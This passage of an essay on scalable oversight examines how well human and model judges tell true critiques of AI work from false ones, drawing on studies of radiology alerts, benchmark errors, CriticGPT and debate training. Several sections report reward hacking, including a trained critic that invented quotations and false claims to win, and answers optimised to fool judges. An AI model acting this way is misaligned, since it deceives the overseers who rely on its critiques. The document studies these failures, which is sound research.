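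Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the use of an AI system in Germany's national breast screening programme. If a radiologist had called a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the radiologist where to look. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts (27%), which led to 204 breast cancer diagnoses. In each of these cases, at least one radiologist had passed over the cancer and then agreed to investigate, which is a success for the critic plan. The figures do not show how many of the other 2,882 women had cancer, so we cannot tell how often a radiologist dismissed a correct alert.

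A study of about 55,000 women in Stockholm gives some reason to worry about that (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025). A panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that the AI or either of two radiologists had flagged. The panel called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those called back had cancer. It called back 14.2% of the women flagged only by one radiologist, but just 3.4% of those called back had cancer. The panel seems to have required much stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on a colleague's. Alternatively, the AI's flags may have been a mixture of a few obvious cancers and many obvious mistakes, in which case the panel may have judged them sensibly.

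The radiologists in these studies were trained to read the images, but they couldn't confirm a mark from the image alone. A pathologist can confirm it by examining tissue from a biopsy, so the radiologist only has to decide whether the mark deserves another test. That is easier than confirming it, but radiologists can't investigate every mark because false alarms put healthy women through needless tests and worry.

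### Errors in answer keys and papers

Experts also make mistakes when they write the answers used to grade AI models. Specialists wrote the 2,500 very hard questions in the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam*, each with an answer and a rationale. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, used its own research agent and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% of their answers (plus or minus about four percentage points) conflicted directly with published research.

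FutureHouse traced much of the problem to the exam's review process. The reviewers were experts, but they did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes, and for many of them that was too little time to check it properly.

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of it have ever existed, that they lasted for about a millisecond, and that chemists predict it would be a solid and fairly reactive. A lay judge can look up all of these facts in a few minutes, but they don't quite settle whether the answer is wrong, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as an error. Oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, and the question's author may have counted every element in that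 column as a noble gas.

Specialists also had trouble judging the answers. In FutureHouse's review, roughly a fifth were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong because they depended on assumptions or opinion. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, later arranged their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. That is lower than FutureHouse's figure, but both are high for questions meant to have one correct answer. If an AI critic reported an error in one of these answers, one expert could easily agree and another disagree.

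Agreement was better on more mechanical mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for errors in published AI papers. The search covered only objective mistakes, in places such as formulas, calculations and tables, and left out judgements such as whether a result was new. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. This is good evidence that experts can confirm errors of this type, but the researchers chose the type because the truth about it is clear, much as Saunders and colleagues chose tasks with easy critiques. The judges were also experts assessing papers in their own field, so the result doesn't show what a weaker judge could do.

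A sign error is about the easiest flaw to confirm once someone points it out. Xena reports that three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Flaws in a long proof can be much harder to confirm. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours of its appearance. A critic can now read 940 pages in an afternoon, but a judge checking whether a reported gap is real may first have to learn the definitions in the 400 pages before it.

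Sometimes a model critiques an answer key by disagreeing with it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, so a physicist in the right field has time to rework a disputed solution, but a grader with only the answer key would have kept marking the correct answers wrong.

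## Telling a true critique from a false one

A judge who upholds every critique never misses a true one, so it isn't enough to know how often a judge upholds true critiques. Call that share the *hit rate*, $h$. The *false-alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of false critiques that the judge upholds. If a share $t$ of all critiques are true, the chance that an upheld critique is true is

$$\frac{th}{th+(1-t)f}.$$

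Suppose 60 of 100 critiques are true and the judge upholds 54 of them, so $t=0.6$ and $h=0.9$. If the judge also upholds 4 of the 40 false critiques ($f=0.1$), then 54 of the 58 upheld critiques are true, or about 93%. If the judge upholds 24 of the false ones ($f=0.6$), 54 of 78 are true, or about 69%. If the judge upholds 36 of them ($f=0.9$), 54 of 90 are true, or 60%, which is the same share as before judging. The formula gives $t$ whenever $h=f$, so in that case the judge's verdict provides no information about whether a critique is true.

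The result also depends on $t$, which the judge doesn't control. At curl, by Stenberg's estimates, $t$ fell from about one report in six to one in 20 or 30. If a maintainer had upheld 90% of the real reports and 10% of the others throughout, 64% of the upheld reports would have been real before the drop and between 24% and 32% after it.

Each additional false critique also makes it more likely that a good answer will be rejected. Suppose one upheld critique is enough to reject an answer, and a critic makes ten false critiques of a good one. A judge that upholds 10% of false critiques ($f=0.1$) will reject the answer about 65% of the time, assuming the ten verdicts are independent. A critic with no limit on its critiques can therefore get a good answer rejected even by a fairly careful judge.

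### Sensitivity and suspicion

Two judges can have very different hit and false-alarm rates and still be equally good at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a judge's *sensitivity* from its *threshold*, which is how much evidence it wants before it objects. The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d'=z(h)-z(f),$$

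where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ has a $d'$ of about 2.6, and so does a judge with $h=0.99$ and $f=0.4$, who simply objects more readily. With $t=0.6$, 93% of the critiques that the cautious judge upholds are true, against 79% for the suspicious one. Training the suspicious judge to see better would be the wrong remedy, because it needs to demand more before objecting.

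In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this theory to study five language models as judges. In each of 19 tasks, a user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, and an assistant recommends one. The recommendation is either correct or breaks exactly one criterion. When it breaks one, a customer review shown to the judge always reveals the problem. Each model judged every recommendation without any account of how the assistant had reached it, and with three accounts of increasing detail. The most detailed account included an assurance that the assistant had double-checked a particular criterion. In the flawed recommendations, this was the criterion the assistant had broken.

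The judges still caught flaws when a recommendation came with a thorough-looking account. Across 4,551 judgments, they rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of those rejections named the right criterion. But when the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about, the judges also rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 60% of those with the most detailed one. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while their sensitivity stayed about the same. The judges had become more suspicious, though accuracy alone would make them look less able.

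Many false alarms came from judges who could not tell which restaurant a review described, so adding the restaurant's name to each review removed much of the problem. Even then, one of Alibaba's Qwen models went from rejecting 25% of correct recommendations to rejecting 65%. Some of the remaining false rejections came from assuming that a restaurant failed a criterion because no review had confirmed it. The Qwen model was as confident when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation as when it correctly accepted one. Two Claude Opus models barely reacted to the detail, so not all model judges respond this way.

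These judges ruled on recommendations, not critiques. Still, a critic could easily persuade a judge who treats "not proven" as "wrong" to reject an answer by complaining that some step lacks support. The experiment also covers only the easy case, in which the evidence against a bad answer is already on the screen.

### When critics are rewarded for winning

A judge's false-alarm rate $f$, measured once, may not hold for other critiques, because it is an average over the false critiques the judge happened to see. Suppose 90% of a critic's false critiques are clumsy, and the judge upholds 2% of those. The other 10% are convincing, and the judge upholds 82% of them. Then $f$ is 10%.

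Now suppose a developer trains the critic by rewarding it each time the judge upholds a critique. The judge rarely upholds clumsy falsehoods, so the critic learns to write convincing ones. If all its false critiques become convincing, $f$ rises to 82%, and with $t=0.6$ and $h=0.9$ the chance that an upheld critique is true falls from 93% to 62%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The original measurement was correct, but only for the mix of critiques the critic wrote before this training.

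Training rewards true critiques too, so it encourages a critic to report the real flaws it can find. But when an answer is sound, only a false critique can earn the reward. Selecting critiques without training the critic causes a similar problem, for instance if the developer generates sixteen critiques and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic by debate, with a weaker model judging solutions to mathematical problems. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge further, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question. One version of its instructions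 told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference in the end because the critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

A 150-word limit on each critique kept the critic from dominating, but it also left less room to explain a subtle error. A true critique may therefore fail to convince the judge because it explains too little.

Other rewards cause different problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for covering as many human-written critiques as possible, and it produced too many critiques. After they changed the reward, it eventually began repeating identical ones.

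A judge can perform well on the examples used to tune it but worse on a larger set, even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a model judge on 15 code directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed 51.9% of the time. A program optimising answers against this judge also found keywords that the judge favoured and added boilerplate full of them around every explanation.

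### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The clearest measurement of a rising false-alarm rate comes from an experiment with answers instead of critiques. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer primary-school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the key only to check whether the answers were correct.

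After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training had made the wrong answers shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong. The judge now accepted 91% of them, up from 65%. If accepting a right answer counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, the formula above gives an accepted answer a 28% chance of being right before training and 21% after. Since about 20% of all answers were right, the judge's approval carried almost no information after training.

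Models from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers, although Zhou had not optimized the answers for them. A Llama model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's rose from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges agreed accepted 55% of the wrong ones, as we would expect from Goldman's point about agreement. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect with judges that reason before ruling. Models trained to earn high scores from these judges learned tricks that also earned high scores from a different judge model on a widely used benchmark.

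Zhou also got the effect without training. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, hardly better than the 27% for a single attempt. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. This left more room for approval to exceed accuracy, because the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned normally and got 84% of answers right, the gap was only about nine points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems near the limit of what the answering model can do, which are also the problems where people most want help.

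### Having the judge commit first

Zhou's simple remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer itself and reject when unsure. It could see the proposed answer in both cases. The judge was able to solve these problems, and its own answers were right 97% of the time, but seeing somebody else's answer had misled it.

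The remedy works because a judge who accepts only answers that match its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so $f$ can't exceed the judge's own error rate. This is a strong guarantee if the judge is good at the task, but nearly worthless otherwise. On the coding problems, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own programs were wrong. The method also requires answers that clearly match or differ, which rules out essays and most research plans.

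Scalable oversight is mostly about judges who can't solve the problem themselves, so they can't use the remedy in this form. They might still be able to commit to an answer to the narrower question that a critique raises. For the "/safedir" function, a judge could look up whether `abspath` resolves symbolic links and write down the answer before reading what the critic says about it. Zhou did not test this, and somebody would have to state the question without revealing the critic's answer. It seems well worth trying, because judges can often answer the narrow question even when they can't do the whole task.

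### Giving way to a rebuttal

A judge may also abandon a correct view because somebody objects. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models that were current in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several Llama models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received a different answer from another model. In about half the cases the original answer was right and the other model's answer was wrong, and the reverse was true in the rest.

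The design gives both rates directly. The rate $h$ is how often the models switched to a right answer, and $f$ is how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The last column shows the formula's result for $t=0.5$.

| How the model met the other answer | $h$ | $f$ | Chance that an accepted rebuttal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral follow-up, answer only | 32% | 16% | 66% |
| Neutral follow-up with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 59% |
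| "The answer should be ..." | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side, with reasoning | 56% | 31% | 64% |

The bare assertion in the third row contains no argument, yet it was by far the most persuasive. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.8% of the right assertions and 97.5% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was almost no help in telling them apart.

Including full reasoning in a rebuttal, rather than the answer alone, doubled the share of mistakes that the models corrected but nearly tripled the share of right answers that they gave up. An accepted rebuttal was therefore less likely to be right when it came with an argument. A critic's explanation is supposed to help the judge check the critique, but here it seems to have worked partly as plain persuasion.

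Showing the two answers side by side worked best overall, with the largest difference between $h$ and $f$. Anyone using a model as a judge should probably start a fresh session and present the critique as one of two positions to compare, rather than as a user's complaint mid-conversation. This is a modest fix, since the side-by-side judges still switched to the wrong answer in almost a third of the cases where they had started with the right one. The models' own answers were also challenged by models of roughly similar ability, so we can't assume the same rates for a weak judge with a much stronger critic.

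### Critiques that look the same

Saunders and colleagues note that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. This problem is more basic than a badly placed threshold. If the judge cannot tell the two kinds of critique apart, it must treat them alike, so $h$ equals $f$ and being more careful would not help.

Suppose one critic says of the original "/safedir" function that `abspath` leaves symbolic links in place, so an attacker can escape from the folder. Another critic says the same of `realpath` in the repaired code. Only the claim about `abspath` is true. A judge with neither the manual nor a computer has the same grounds for believing either claim, but a judge with the manual can tell them apart in a minute. So whether two critiques are indistinguishable depends on what the judge can check, and the objection applies fully only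 where the judge can check nothing.

To help tell valid critiques from invalid ones, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw and to record the flaw. The same writers then assessed critiques that other people made of those summaries. They judged 71% of the critiques valid when the critics had help from a model and 73% when the critics had no help, so the help did not noticeably lead people to accept bad critiques.

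Planting flaws is a sensible check, but it relies on somebody who knows the truth in advance. There is no such person when people later use the critic on work that nobody understands. Planted flaws also mainly measure the hit rate. To measure false alarms, an experimenter needs answers known to be good and false critiques that are as persuasive as the critic can make them.

### Sending a second critic after the first

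The usual reply is that a second critic can point out the flaws in a false critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest training "critiquers of critiquers" as a later step. If the first critic claims that `realpath` leaves links in place, the second can show the judge the line in the manual that contradicts this.

For this to work, the second critic has to notice that the critique is false and have a reason to report it. The judge also has to be able to check the reply, which is the same assumption originally made about the critique. A dishonest second critic could say that the manual contradicts the true complaint about `abspath`, and the judge could expose the lie only by opening the manual. Further rounds help if they lead to a statement the judge can check. Otherwise, the judge has to decide which of two critics to trust, instead of choosing between a critic and an answer. Kenton and colleagues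 also cite a finding from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find problems in mathematical proofs and grade each proof, with a reward that depended on how close the grade was to an expert's. The model could therefore give a flawed proof the right low grade, justify it with an invented flaw, and still earn the full reward. To prevent this, they trained a second model on experts' ratings of proof critiques, and made the first model's reward also depend on whether the second model judged the reported flaws to be real and serious enough to justify the grade.

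The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. The gain is less impressive because the same checker supplied the reward and scored the improvement. Shao and colleagues defend this design by arguing that reviewing a reported issue is easier than finding one. They also say that quality checks showed good agreement between their automatic labels and experts' judgements, which is better evidence, but they give no figure.

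*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) directly supports the idea that a named error is easier to judge. They used one model both to propose errors in mathematical solutions and to check each proposal separately. On research-level problems, the model scored 0.68 at telling valid whole solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at telling serious proposed errors from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two scores come from different sets of cases, so part of the gap may not be due to the task being easier. But proposing and checking errors also worked better for judging whole solutions. When allowed to reject no more than 5% of the valid ones, this method caught 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for repeated votes on the solution as a whole.

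Nie and colleagues' results on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, are more worrying. The checker voted 16 times on each proposed error, and every vote threshold that accepted all the valid solutions also accepted all the invalid ones. This means all 16 votes upheld a false critique of at least one valid solution, so asking the same model repeatedly did not prevent the mistake. Training the checker on examples of serious, minor and invented errors raised the share of invalid solutions it rejected from 0% to 86%, and it still accepted every valid one. But the training labels depended on reference answers or on solutions already known to be valid, and such labels are unavailable for the problems where people most need critics.

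### True but trivial

Even a judge who could perfectly tell true critiques from false ones might reject good answers. Suppose 60 of 100 critiques are true but only 15 describe a flaw that matters. If the judge rejects an answer for every true critique, three-quarters of the rejections will be over trivial flaws. CriticGPT's nitpicks were true but trivial in this way. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, though this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

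Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its automatic code reviewer. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs, and put its value at

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

If a report has a 70% chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check, saves an hour if right and wastes another twenty minutes if wrong, checking it saves an average of 0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 26 minutes. Checking a comment about a typing mistake loses a minute if the comment is certainly right but saves only one minute and takes two to check. OpenAI therefore chose a reviewer that misses some real bugs but makes fewer pointless comments. For the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, it prefers the opposite balance, because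 a false alarm there does less harm than a missed mistake.

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the hard term to estimate. A judge may be able to confirm a bug from one line of code and a page of a manual, but how much harm the bug would do depends on how people use the program, as with the symlinks in "/safedir". Nie and colleagues have their checker sort proposed errors into "not real", "minor" and "substantial", and point out that an error too small to matter in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in working software. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) uses similar categories for mistakes in olympiad proofs and concedes that a "minor gap" may just be a concise argument. A weaker judge can't settle this from its own reading, because the difference depends on what a more competent reader can fill in.

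People find it hard to tell a true critique from a false one, even on easy material. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, two labellers comparing the same pair of critiques agreed on which was more helpful about 75% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed when comparing the summaries being critiqued. This casts some doubt on the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, although people can agree that a flaw exists and reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

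In mathematics, how serious a flaw is often depends on whether anyone can repair it. Nie and colleagues ran their system, with stronger models, on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical preprints and found mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions all held after revision. A reader who could confirm the mistakes but not repair them might well have rejected 11 sound results.

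The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was easy to confirm, but in 1890 nobody could say whether a cleverer argument would fix it. Heawood used part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, but the proof for four took another 86 years.

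## What happened when people judged answers with AI critiques

Most experiments with human judges have measured whether people report more flaws when an AI critic helps them. Any increase depends on how often the critic names a real flaw and how often the person accepts it. People can accept a critique without checking it, so even a large increase does not show that anyone confirmed a flaw.

### Planted flaws in summaries

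For their 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues hired labellers who were fluent in English. Each labeller got a passage and a summary of what it said about one topic, and wrote down as many faults in the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful the critique was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

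Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Labellers reported the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Assuming that the critiques never made anyone overlook a flaw they would have found alone, they helped labellers catch about a quarter of the flaws they would otherwise have missed (18 of every 73). The critic may have named only a quarter of those flaws, with the labellers accepting every one, or it may have named half, with the labellers rejecting half of these true critiques. The published results are consistent with both explanations, and the second would count against the critic plan.

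The data that Saunders and colleagues released could settle this, because they include the critiques each labeller saw as well as the ones the labeller used. Somebody would have to mark which of the critiques shown named the planted flaw, then count how many of those the labeller ignored. The paper doesn't report that count, and readers can't work it out from the ten printed examples, which list only critiques that labellers used.

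In one example, a misleading summary says that soldiers came to take a girl's mother, and the model's critique says that they took her father. A labeller can check this by finding the sentence in the story. Another summary mentions a man moving into a silver bus, and the critique says that the text contains nothing about this. This takes more work to check because the labeller has to search the whole text, but anyone who can read can do it. OpenAI estimated that evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes and said its models were no more capable than people at the task. So the experiment tested capable judges who had overlooked something rather than weaker ones.

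Saunders and colleagues also tried supporting each critique with quotations from the passage or summary, which should make it easier to confirm. Labellers saved a little under a minute but found no more flaws, which suggests that difficulty checking critiques was not what limited the number they found. Highlighting the longest phrases that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

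Labellers also became harsher when they had critiques. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, against 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They could have been judging better or just been more suspicious. The writers of the misleading summaries judged nearly the same share of critiques valid in both cases, which is evidence against suspicion alone. But some of the labellers' verdicts were strange. The labeller who adopted the critique about the girl's father called the error "critical" and then, probably by mistake, gave the summary seven out of seven, the mark for a perfect answer. Another marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful but "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. Verdicts like these make it less surprising that two labellers disagreed on which of two critiques was better about a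 quarter of the time.

Saunders and colleagues first tried a design that came closer to measuring judgement. Labellers compared answers, and the combined verdict of five unaided people was treated as correct. Critiques written by people helped a single labeller significantly. The model's critiques gave only small gains, which could have been chance, and the team dropped the design because it needed too much labelling. So the best-known evidence that AI critiques help people is about listing faults, and the test of whether they help people choose the better answer was inconclusive.

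### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues gave people a harder task in their study of CriticGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which contractors could keep, edit or delete, and they could add others.

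Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and raters preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. This is some of the best evidence that people can reject false critiques, since the contractors must have deleted some of them. They left others in, since the assisted reviews still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than reviews by people working alone. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many true comments the contractors deleted.

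One example from McAleese and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell real flaws from invented ones. A programmer had written functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. One CriticGPT comment was that the code ignores the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. Another was that the program imports a library under the name "Crypto" when the library's "preferred" name is "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which. A reader can check the first complaint in the code, which puts the tag into a throwaway variable and never uses it. The complaint about names is therefore more likely to be hallucinated, but a reader needs the library's documentation to be sure.

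The people who rated the critiques were given a description of the bug, so they mostly had to decide whether a critique mentioned it. They agreed much more about this than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ordinary code that had received low ratings and they had no description of a bug. This fits the worry that contractors would struggle to check obscure claims, although some of the disagreement may have been about style or importance.

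McAleese and colleagues also applied a version of CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. If the critic reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

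The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% covers all "flawless" answers. If the critic had objected to a quarter of the answers, the contractors would have downgraded 6% of the whole set, just as they did without it. The critic would still have left them far fewer answers to check. The contractors did not accept every critique, since they chose not to downgrade 76% of the answers the critic had objected to. But nobody independently established which of their verdicts were right, so the 24% measures how often they upheld a serious critique, not how often the critique was correct.

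For an experiment described in the paper's appendix, McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had twenty minutes to say which was correct, without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic missed the bugs, because they had generated many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique of each solution. If so, the contractors saw too few accurate critiques for the experiment to test whether they could confirm them.

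These results are now mostly of historical interest as measurements of critics, because the models that wrote the critiques were far weaker than current ones. A current critic would probably find many of the bugs that CriticGPT missed. The results about people have aged much less since, as McAleese and colleagues say, models will keep getting more intelligent but humans will not.

### Critiques of critiques

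If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators who had bachelor's degrees. The annotators worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. They had up to twenty minutes per question at each stage and could not use outside references.

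In the first stage, an annotator answered the question and explained their reasoning. In the second, another annotator read two such answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. In the third, an annotator also read two critiques before writing an assessment and choosing an answer. Because each stage draws on more people's work, Wen and colleagues also calculated how accurate a simple vote among five first-stage answers would have been, for about the same total effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 64 questions in each task.

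| Task | One person's answer | Vote of five answers | After a critique | After a critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and in most tasks people also became faster and more confident. But much of the gain comes from having more people look at each question. In the civil service task, accuracy with critiques of critiques was 16 points higher than with a single answer, but only about two points higher than with a vote of five, a difference of one or two questions out of 64. The gain over the vote is more convincing in mathematics, at nearly nine points. Wen and colleagues added another level of critique for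 two of the tasks, and accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics.

Oversight requires people to judge work by systems that outperform them, but in the earlier experiment people judged other people's work of similar quality to their own. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with harder questions, on which two of Alibaba's Qwen models did better than the annotators. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and people judged only the last item in each chain. This table gives the people's accuracy in per cent.

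| Test and model | Answering alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.75 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.75 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.38 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 |

People did much better with the model's work than alone, and in most cases better than the work they were judging. Their accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the model's previous stage to 8.6 points above it. But accuracy no longer rose steadily with each level, and in three of the four rows it fell at the last one. The larger model's fall in mathematics, from 70.31% to 65.62%, is three questions out of 64, so it may well be chance. Six of the eight changes between these judging levels are no larger than that,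 and the other two are rises of five questions, both in English.

Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for comparing stages, since the model's attempts need to differ, but it removes the consistent errors that a human overseer most needs to catch.

The stages also don't test whether people can confirm a flaw once it has been pointed out. At every stage the annotator chooses an answer to the original question, usually from rival answers. If the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and the annotator can choose by working out the question alone, following the majority or going with the clearer explanation. The annotators' guidelines present as high quality a critique that agrees with an answer partly because a mismatch in wording looks like a trap set by the examiner. That reasoning is sensible in an exam, but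 it wouldn't help someone check an AI system's research plan, because no examiner wrote the plan.

A much larger trial tested AI comments on people's critiques. For ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, a language model commented on more than 20,000 reviews of submitted papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the design, which randomly assigned who got feedback. The comments arrived about an hour after a review was submitted, and the reviewer could revise the review or ignore them. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became about 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative. Reviewers evidently found some of the comments worth acting on, but the rate of updating doesn't show how well they told good comments from bad ones. A reviewer can add detail because the request seems reasonable,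 or ignore a correct comment for lack of time.

### Research that never contradicts the model

Before these experiments, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that this improvement may not have come from people questioning the model until its mistakes showed. On a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages in the conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones.

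Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise copied the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores about 48%. By copying the model whenever they don't know, they score 72%. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points and catches no errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

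The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this, because people would also send more messages about harder questions and get more of those wrong. The pattern did not appear on a second test, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. Recchia and colleagues point out that few people could have known those answers in advance, so the simple strategy would not have helped them. People may therefore have really questioned the model on the story task.

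Their own main experiment made deference easier to see. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer with its reasons, then spent about twenty minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 75%.

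Half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the questions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. They leaned more strongly towards right answers than wrong ones, so the research helped somewhat. But people who had the guidance moved as far towards wrong answers as those without it, and less far towards right ones.

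The participants' explanations show how research can make people more confident in a mistake. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. Another, who could not follow a legal question, had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is correct if the person wouldn't recognise one, and many people wouldn't after researching the law of evidence for twenty minutes.

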